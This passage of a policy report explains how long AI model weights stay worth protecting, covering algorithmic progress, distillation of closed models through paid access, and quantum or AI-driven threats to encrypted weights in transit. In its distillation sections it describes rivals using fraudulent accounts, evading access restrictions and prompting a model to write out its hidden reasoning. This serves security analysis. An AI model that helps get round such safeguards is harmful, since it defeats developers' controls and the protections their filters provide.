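| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 11 months | 37 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 2.9 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and text | 1.6 times | 18 months | 61 months |

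### Cheaper and more plentiful chips

The formula measures computation, but a rival pays in money, and each dollar buys more computation every year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

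Together, the two trends cut the cost by a factor of 2.8 × 1.49, or about 4.2, each year. The cost of matching GPT-4 would then fall from $78 million to about $19 million after one year and $59,000 after five. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the drop, even at the slow historical rate.

Chips are also more plentiful. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that five American technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The supply of chips has grown for everyone, but a would-be rival may still struggle to get enough of them in one place.

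All these costs are for one successful training run. A rival also has to pay for staff, failed runs and experiments, and experiments take up most of the computation that AI companies buy. The rival spends less on all of these if someone else has already found out what works.

### Ideas that spread

Developers used to publish most of their methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that new methods had come to spread mainly through employees who change companies. Ideas are hard to keep secret because they can be conveyed briefly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an important one can leak through a casual conversation or a conference talk, whereas stealing the weights requires moving terabytes of data.

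Even learning only that something is possible helps a rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has succeeded, the others know that the effort can succeed.

For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the full method. The team knew the general outline of the design but not the details of the network or how DeepMind had trained it. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the computation.

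Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. The best-known, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train it and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. At the historical rate, a tenfold reduction in training compute should take 27 months. DeepSeek took about four, so ordinary algorithmic progress can't be the whole explanation, unless the guess about o1 is badly wrong. Knowing that the approach worked must have helped, and distillation may have too. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

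Even with a perfect description of a new method, a rival would need time to catch up. It would still have to do a training run, which might take three months, and would usually have to experiment first. Meanwhile, the leader keeps improving its own models and can borrow the rival's ideas too, especially if the rival publishes them.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

Leading AI developers often keep their lead even though matching a given model gets much cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues explain this by two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. An advance that lets a small company train a model as good as last year's best also lets the largest company train a better model than anyone has had before.

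The performance effect is large. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. Better methods and data would add about 0.3 points a year even without more computation. The rest comes mainly from bigger training runs, which the richest developers can afford most easily.

A rough calculation shows how the lead can stay constant. Suppose the leader uses R times as much computation as a follower. Methods improve by a factor of a each year, and both companies increase their computation by a factor of g each year. The follower matches the leader's present model after

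12 × log(R) / log(a × g) months

Epoch AI treats a tenfold gap in computation as typical of Chinese and open-weight developers, so R = 10. Computation for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so g = 5. The follower needs about ten and a half months with the historical a = 2.8, and about seven with a = 10, which is close to the measured lags. This match is partly luck, because all three inputs are rough and the followers' computation has grown a little more slowly than the leaders'. But the wait stays the same as long as R, a and g do. If the leader pulled ahead to 30 times the follower's computation, the wait would rise from seven months to about ten.

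The lead could also shrink. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that each extra dollar spent on computation improves a model less than the last, so models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones. The measured lags show no clear sign of this so far, but it can still happen on tasks that have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them very little since. If a dangerous task needs only a fixed level of skill, keeping weights secret stops protecting against that task once an open-weight model reaches that level, even if the leaders' newest models are far better at everything else.

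A stolen model loses its lead over open-weight models even if the developer keeps its own. Suppose open-weight models always trail the developer's newest model by eight months, and a thief copies that model on the day of its release, 1 January. The copy is eight months ahead of the best open-weight model in January, four months ahead in May, and level with it in September. By then the copy probably also costs more to run, since the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The developer's newest model is still eight months ahead, but the thief would have to break in a second time to get it.

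## How selling access lets rivals copy capability

A rival can copy much of what a closed model can do without stealing its weights, by paying for access, saving the answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it helps explain why matching a leading model gets cheaper so quickly. It also weakens the case for guarding weights, because they are less worth stealing if any customer can copy part of the model's ability.

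### From prompts to a new model

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. In the original method, published in 2015, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible output, which for a language model would be every possible next token. Companies that sell access don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that method, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so rivals now train on the text of the answers alone.

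The rival starts with prompts, which are questions and tasks in the area it wants to improve. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that a typical set has about a million prompts and that getting good ones is often the hardest part.

The rival then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It also wants the reasoning behind each answer, because the answer alone teaches the student little about how to reach it. Closed developers usually hide that reasoning, so rivals look for ways to make the teacher write it out.

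Next, the rival throws away bad answers. A program can check most answers in mathematics and code. When DeepSeek prepared training data from its own models, it collected several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and dropped reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

In the training step, the student processes a prompt x and the teacher's answer, which consists of the tokens y1, y2 and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

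loss = −[log q(y1 | x) + log q(y2 | x, y1) + …]

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considered 1% likely adds 4.6 to the loss, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.1. The procedure is the same as in pre-training, but the text is much better suited to the task.

Finally, the student goes through reinforcement learning without the teacher. It attempts each task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The teacher's answers are of little use here because the student has to learn from its own attempts.

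The rival never sees the teacher's weights. The student can have a different size and design, and its own weights differ from the teacher's but produce similar answers to similar prompts. The rival saves money because the teacher's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. But the student learns only from the situations the prompts cover, so it picks up only part of the teacher's ability. It also picks up some accidental habits, which according to Lambert is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

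### How much computation it saves

A distillation project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

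The best-documented experiment is DeepSeek's own. In January 2025 the company trained several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while building DeepSeek-R1, most of them reasoning problems. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples come to about 4 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of creating the data at $10,000, out of $294,000 for all the training that turned DeepSeek's existing base model into R1.

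The table shows the students' scores on AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and the second column counts only those 37 billion.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
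| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled version of the same model scored 26 and 7 points higher without any reinforcement learning. A rival that distills a closed model should expect weaker results, since DeepSeek had all of its own teacher's reasoning.

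Epoch AI used these results in April 2026 to estimate how much computation distillation saves. Judged by GPQA Diamond, it cut the pre-training a student needed several-fold. Judged by MATH, it cut it by a factor of a hundred or more. A saving that varies this much between two tests is a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch looked for broader evidence:

- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using six times fewer tokens. Other improvements contributed, so six is an upper limit for distillation.
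- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch judges that distillation probably reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Epoch calls its own evidence shoddy, and the examples measure different things (tokens in one, weights in the other), so "several-fold" is about as precise as anyone can be.

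A rough calculation converts this into time. Suppose distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of three. If followers' computing budgets grow fivefold a year and methods improve by a factor of between 2.8 and 10, the saving is worth

12 × log(3) / log(5 × 2.8) ≈ 5 months, or 12 × log(3) / log(5 × 10) ≈ 3.4 months

The measured lag of six to eight months already includes this help, so a developer shouldn't subtract it again. The calculation suggests that the lag would grow by a few months if distillation stopped. That estimate is probably too high, because followers would find substitutes.

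### Who copied whom in 2026

American developers had complained about distillation since R1 appeared, and in February 2026 they made detailed accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers. Then Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

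Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The requests focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and used Claude to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

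Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. By comparison, Olmo 3's set of worked examples had 20 billion. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's share comes to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this share was too small to matter for the company's next large model. DeepSeek used a similar amount to distil R1 into the Qwen models, but those were small models with much more to learn.

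The US government took up the complaint in April, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo, quoted by ASIS International, that foreign campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and greatly shortened their work.

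Some of the details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have helped with later DeepSeek models but not with the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected it. These problems don't undermine the basic claim that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic supports that claim with payment patterns and request data that it traced to particular staff.

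China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had already made the point about American companies in July. The foreign ministry dismissed the US claims as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. DeepSeek has separately denied that R1 learned by copying other models' answers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed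 in Landmark Paper*.

The Chinese government is right that borrowing goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. But the Chinese developers published those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

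How long weights need to stay secret depends more on how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress than on who broke which rules. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

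The second view fits the technical evidence better. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, argues that a teacher model's answers mostly give a student model a good start before reinforcement learning produces the large gains. DeepSeek showed that this start is optional by training R1-Zero, a version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone. The Zyphra developer also argues that Chinese companies distil because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write out solutions, and that they could hire experts in China if they lost access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with their own data.

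Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that open-weight developers keep up in large part by constantly distilling the best closed models, but expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. If so, distillation explains some months of the catching up, and perhaps fewer each year.

### What a student fails to learn

Small student models lose a lot on harder problems. In DeepSeek's experiment, the smallest Qwen model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

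Student models can also do well on familiar problems without learning the general skill. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models often solve a problem in one direction but fail on its reverse. For example, a student might correctly work out 5 − 2 = 3 but get 3 + 2 wrong. A developer that distils with a set of tests in mind may therefore get a model whose scores overstate its ability, which is another reason to trust private tests more than public ones.

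A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The briefer teacher's student scored 56.88% and the other student scored 58.96%, apparently because the short reasoning left out steps that the student needed. The method relied on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which customers of a closed model don't get, so the result may not apply exactly to them. But Lambert reports that developers using ordinary distillation have also struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often do better with a smaller one.

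Skill at long tasks is harder to copy than skill at short answers. A model that works for hours on a large program has to recover from its own mistakes, which differ from those of the model it copies, and it learns to do this by practising. According to Interconnects, generating the practice attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them. A rival therefore still needs many chips, realistic practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results, however many answers it has bought.

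A rival also can't distil answers that the teacher model refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models on many general tests but scored less than half the leaders' average of 76.2% on ExploitBench. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of it. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because exploit writing is also a long task that needs practice of its own. In any case, the protection was brief, since GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits within months.

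### Making distillation harder

Developers can make distillation harder while still selling access. They can verify customers' identities, look for thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, and hide the model's reasoning, as Google did with Gemini. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less.

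Nobody knows how well such alterations work against a determined rival. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined one method and found that whether it counts as effective depends on assumptions about how many queries the attacker can make, how much other data it has, and how it interacts with the service. A defence that stops a poorly funded student project may do little against a company with thousands of accounts and its own training data.

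The law offers limited help. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that trade secret protection requires a company to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, while anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. A developer can sue a customer for breaking its terms of service, but it would have to identify the customer behind a false name and enforce a judgment abroad.

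The surest defence is to sell the most powerful models only to selected customers, or not at all. That reduces revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up selling general access. As long as the service is open to the public, a developer can make distillation slower and more expensive but probably can't stop it.

### Does distillation make guarding the weights pointless?

The case against weight security is roughly that rivals can copy a model by asking it questions, which is cheaper and safer than breaking into a data centre. On this view, a developer that spends heavily on guarding the weights while selling answers to the public still leaves rivals a way to copy the model.

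Brundage replied in early 2025 that people overstated the effect of distillation. Even if DeepSeek had partly distilled R1 from o1, which he did not consider proven, R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He also expected that distillation would sometimes not be enough and an attacker would want the actual weights, for example because the base model mattered. He argued that developers should learn how to protect weights even if many models don't need protection, since some will be very expensive, trained on sensitive data or used for sensitive work.

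His reply has held up fairly well. Open-weight models still trail by months, and by more on long tasks than on short ones, despite the large-scale distillation that Anthropic described. But the objection does apply to a popular model that has been on sale for half a year. By then rivals have copied many of its everyday abilities into models that anyone can download, so a thief who wants help with ordinary programming gains almost nothing from stealing the weights.

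Before release, guarding the weights protects a model's capability almost completely. While a company tests a finished model privately, rivals can't query it except through an insider or an early tester, so they have no answers to distil. A thief who copies the weights during that time gets the whole model at once, whereas a rival that waits can start collecting answers on release day but still has to train a student model on them, which probably takes months.

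After a model's release, keeping its weights secret protects only the capabilities that distillation can't copy. These include skill at long tasks, breadth that a smaller student model would lose, and dangerous abilities that the developer's filters keep from customers. Stolen weights are also much more useful for distillation than access to the service. Anyone who has them can see the hidden reasoning and the probability of every token, switch off the filters, and run as many queries as the available chips allow.

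Distillation requires the ability to train a strong model, whereas a thief only has to run one. A criminal group that can't train models has to steal the weights or wait for another developer to publish a distilled model. If a company uses its best model only internally, rivals can't collect the model's answers, so they would have to steal the weights or develop the same abilities themselves.

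## Encrypted copies recorded now and read years later

A thief who can't get into a developer's computers could still record the encrypted weights as they travel between data centres, and keep the recording until a machine exists that can decrypt it. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data this way. The attack is a danger to records that must stay private for decades. Weights will usually have lost their value before anyone can read them, although some undisclosed discoveries of late 2026 make that less certain.

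### Which part of the encryption could break

Two computers that want to communicate privately first agree on a secret key, a step called the key exchange. In the classic method, Diffie-Hellman, they start from two public numbers, such as 5 and 23. One computer secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder when 5^15 is divided by 23, which is 19. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and divides by 23 again. Both 19^6 and 8^15 leave a remainder of 2, so the computers now share the key 2 without either having sent it.

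An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, and has to work out one of the secret powers. With numbers this small, trial and error is enough. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, and the search is far beyond ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could find the secret power with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The same algorithm factors large numbers, which breaks RSA, the other widely used public-key method.

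After the key exchange, the computers encrypt the data with a symmetric method, in which both sides use the same key. The usual strong choice is AES-256, which has 2^256 possible keys. The best known general quantum attack would still need about 2^128 steps, one after another, which would take around 10^22 years at a billion steps per second. An attacker would therefore work out the key from the recorded key exchange instead, and use it to decrypt the rest of the recording.

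### When weights cross a network

An attacker's main opportunity to record encrypted weights is on the long-distance cables between sites. Weights travel between sites when the developer copies them from the training site to storage, to each data centre that runs the model, and perhaps to a cloud partner. They also move between machines inside a data centre, but someone who can record traffic there has already broken in. Customers' traffic contains prompts and answers, so recording it yields no weights.

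On a 100-gigabit link, such a transfer takes two minutes for a 1.5-terabyte file and 16 minutes for a 12-terabyte one. The recording fits on a few drives at most, so a state that taps the right cable at the right time can easily store it. The attacker can't see what the traffic contains, but a steady flow of several terabytes shortly before a product launch is a fair clue that it contains model weights.

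Modern connections also create a new key each time, so splitting the file across many connections forces the attacker to break many keys. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which describes one proposed quantum computer, estimates up to an hour for each elliptic-curve key. At that rate, a file split across 1,000 connections would take up to about six weeks to decrypt. A developer can also avoid the key exchange by carrying an AES key to the other site by hand or shipping the encrypted drives.

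### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether data is at risk. Data is exposed if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until the owner has new encryption in place, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The owner's delay counts because data goes out under the old encryption until the switch is finished, and the last of it must stay secret for another x years.

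Suppose a developer needs two years to switch (y = 2) and a quantum computer that can break the old key exchange is five years away (z = 5).

- Weights that matter for one year give 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than 5. The developer sends the last vulnerable copy at the end of year two, and it stops mattering at the end of year three. The attacker can read it two years after that.
- Personal records that matter for ten years give 10 + 2 = 12, which is more than 5. The attacker can read the first records in year five, halfway through the time they should stay private. The last ones need protection until year 12, so they are exposed for seven years.

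One year is a reasonable estimate of how long most weights need to stay secret, since a lag of six to eight months plus three months of private testing comes to nine to eleven months. With these values of y and z, even a model with an unusually long lead would be safe if its weights mattered for no more than three years.

The time needed to change the encryption, y, doesn't apply to data that has already been recorded, because the owner can no longer change how that copy was encrypted. Weights that are sent over a cable today and need to stay secret for one year are exposed only if someone can break the key exchange within that year.

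### How soon a quantum computer could do it

Researchers measure a quantum computer's size in qubits, its basic units. Qubits make frequent errors, so most of the qubits in a useful machine would correct the errors of the others. Membrey (2026) recounts in *AI and encryption* that in 2012 researchers thought breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would take a billion qubits, and that by 2019 the estimate was 20 million. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Google's Craig Gidney lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, running for less than a week.

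The estimates published in 2026 are lower still, but the lowest ones depend on hardware that is harder to build:

- *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts a machine for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves at half a million qubits. It also discusses a design called Pinnacle, which might break 2,048-bit RSA with fewer than 100,000. Pinnacle would run for nearly a month and needs each qubit to connect to ten others, compared with four in the larger machine.
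- Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, divide the work among many smaller machines. Their design needs very fast quantum links between them.
- The cat-qubit study needs only about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days for 2,048-bit RSA. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the estimate assumes that this kind never occurs.

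According to Membrey, the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits. Gidney's method would need thousands of times more, though the most optimistic design would need perhaps only a hundred times more. Membrey leads research at a company that sells post-quantum encryption, but the figures he cites show the same fall as the technical papers.

Forecasts of the date vary widely. In a survey by the Global Risk Institute, experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 28% to 49%, the highest range in the survey's history. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be 9% to 18% within three years (the total for one-year weights in the example) and 33% to 55% within twelve (the total for the personal records). The true chance for the next three years is probably lower, because builders still have so far to go.

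Some specialists expect it sooner. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in April 2026 that hardware experts now expect such a machine around 2029, according to Ivezic's *Aaronson Warns* (2026). That would make z roughly two to three years. A developer that took two years to switch would then have no safety margin, even for weights that must stay secret for only one year.

Official deadlines are a weaker guide to z, because they also allow for secrets that must last decades and equipment that is slow to replace. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to discourage RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). An executive order from June 2026 requires new key exchange on the most important government systems by 2030 (Matishak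 and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Google recommends finishing the change by 2029.

NIST published its timetable on 27 October and was revising it by 3 December, when it promised a faster one (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). By then, the government had concerns besides quantum computers.

### Attacks with ordinary computers

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit RSA number on ordinary hardware. He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, according to Hive Systems' *AI Encryption Warning*. The record was 829 bits from 2020 until that month.

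These records don't bring 2,048-bit keys within reach, because the work grows very steeply with the size of the number. For the best published method, the number field sieve, the work to factor a number N is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one, which is consistent with Hive Systems' judgement that anyone with a data centre full of graphics chips can now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one, or 35 doublings. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the cost would fall to that of the September record in 60 years.

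A better factoring algorithm could change that, and AI has become very good at finding new mathematics. But the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap in its guidance of 2 December. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, infers from this that AI has made no progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026).

Elliptic curves may be at greater risk. The NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, without naming the methods or the companies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to work out what they had found. The agency told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two large ones, which suggests a weakness in the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519. It reported no major advance in quantum hardware, so the attack probably runs on ordinary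 computers. These curves protect the key exchange in most connections that do not yet use post-quantum methods.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) infers less from the same list because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA. This is a good reason not to rely on the list, but other evidence has since appeared. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that a reliable source told him of a break in P-256. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Some weakness in the 256-bit curves now seems more likely than not.

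Nobody outside the small group of people with access has said how serious the discoveries are. Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if no one can exploit the weakness. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A new attack that took 2^100 steps would be a famous result but still useless to a thief, while many organisations could carry out one that took 2^64. American agencies say that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", and British officials also see no immediate threat, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Valsorda points out that the American wording does not rule out an attack that only a few rich organisations can afford, and those are the ones most likely to have tapped a cable between data centres.

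The attack may not stay secret for long either. The Information reported that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. Schneier expects this restriction to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. If they trail in mathematics by six to eight months, as they do in general ability, others could find the same weakness during 2027.

The table applies Mosca's inequality to different dates for the break, assuming that the owner still needs two years to switch.

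| When someone can break the old key exchange | z | Weights that matter for one year (x + y = 3) | Records that matter for ten years (x + y = 12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now, with a practical attack on 256-bit curves | 0 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Around 2029, as some hardware experts expect | 2 to 3 | Borderline | Exposed |
| In five years | 5 | Safe | Exposed |
| In ten years | 10 | Safe | Exposed |

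Recorded weights would clearly be worth decrypting only in the first row. That row applies only to transfers that rely on the smaller curves alone.

### Are weights long-lived assets?

Companies that sell security products often cite model weights as a reason to buy post-quantum encryption. Security Boulevard's *The Future of AI Cyber Security* (2026) claims that attackers are collecting proprietary weights now, and that weights that stay commercially valuable for more than three to five years are "already compromised". Security Boulevard's *Can Your AI Infrastructure Withstand Quantum Decryption* (2026) says AI is built on long-lived assets, because companies spend months or years refining their models.

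The condition in the first article is roughly Mosca's inequality. It is reasonable, but few weights meet it. How long a model stays valuable depends mainly on how soon others match it, and has little to do with how long the company spent making it.

GPT-3 was a leading model when OpenAI introduced it in 2020. A spy who recorded its encrypted weights in 2021 and decrypted them today, five years later, would have a worse model than one anyone can download for free. That free model runs on a gaming graphics card and scores about as well as o3, which OpenAI released almost five years after GPT-3. Even at the slow historical rate, five years of algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about 180.

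There is also no public evidence that anyone has recorded weights in transit. The NSA's warning is about encrypted information in general. A spy agency that records everything on a cable may well have some weights in its archive. But time on an early quantum computer would be scarce, and the agency would have little reason to use it to decrypt an obsolete model when the same archive contains diplomatic and military messages.

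A few models' weights could stay sensitive for longer. A company might keep a model with an exceptional dangerous ability to itself, and rivals might not match it for years. Weights can also reveal personal data from the training text, and that data stays sensitive after the model is obsolete. The articles make a stronger case when they include training data and customers' queries among the things at risk, since both can contain facts that stay private for decades.

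### Why developers should switch anyway

Post-quantum key exchange adds little overhead, and it protects the other traffic on the same links as well as the weights. NIST's main standard for it, ML-KEM, replaces the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman with problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. No one knows a practical way to solve these problems, even with a quantum computer.

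ML-KEM-768, the common version, adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the data the two computers exchange when they connect, and the calculation takes well under a millisecond. AES still encrypts the file itself, so this overhead doesn't grow with the size of the file. For a transfer as large as Kimi K3, the extra data is about one part in 700 million of the total.

Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, already support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH, a standard tool for logging in to remote computers. A developer that sends weights between its own sites controls the software at both ends, so it can probably switch those links to ML-KEM in much less than two years. After the switch, y is zero for new transfers.

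Schneier reasonably worries that AI may find more weaknesses in the new methods than in the old ones, because cryptographers have studied them for less time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-KEM uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM this way. The group expects the attack to improve, but it advises organisations to keep switching to the new methods because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old ones.

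The usual protection against an unexpected break in one key exchange method is a hybrid, which runs an old method and a new one together and derives the key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. The most widely available hybrid combines Curve25519 with the newer ML-KEM-768, and the NSA now accepts it despite having opposed hybrids before. If AI has found a practical attack on Curve25519, ML-KEM still protects the recording.

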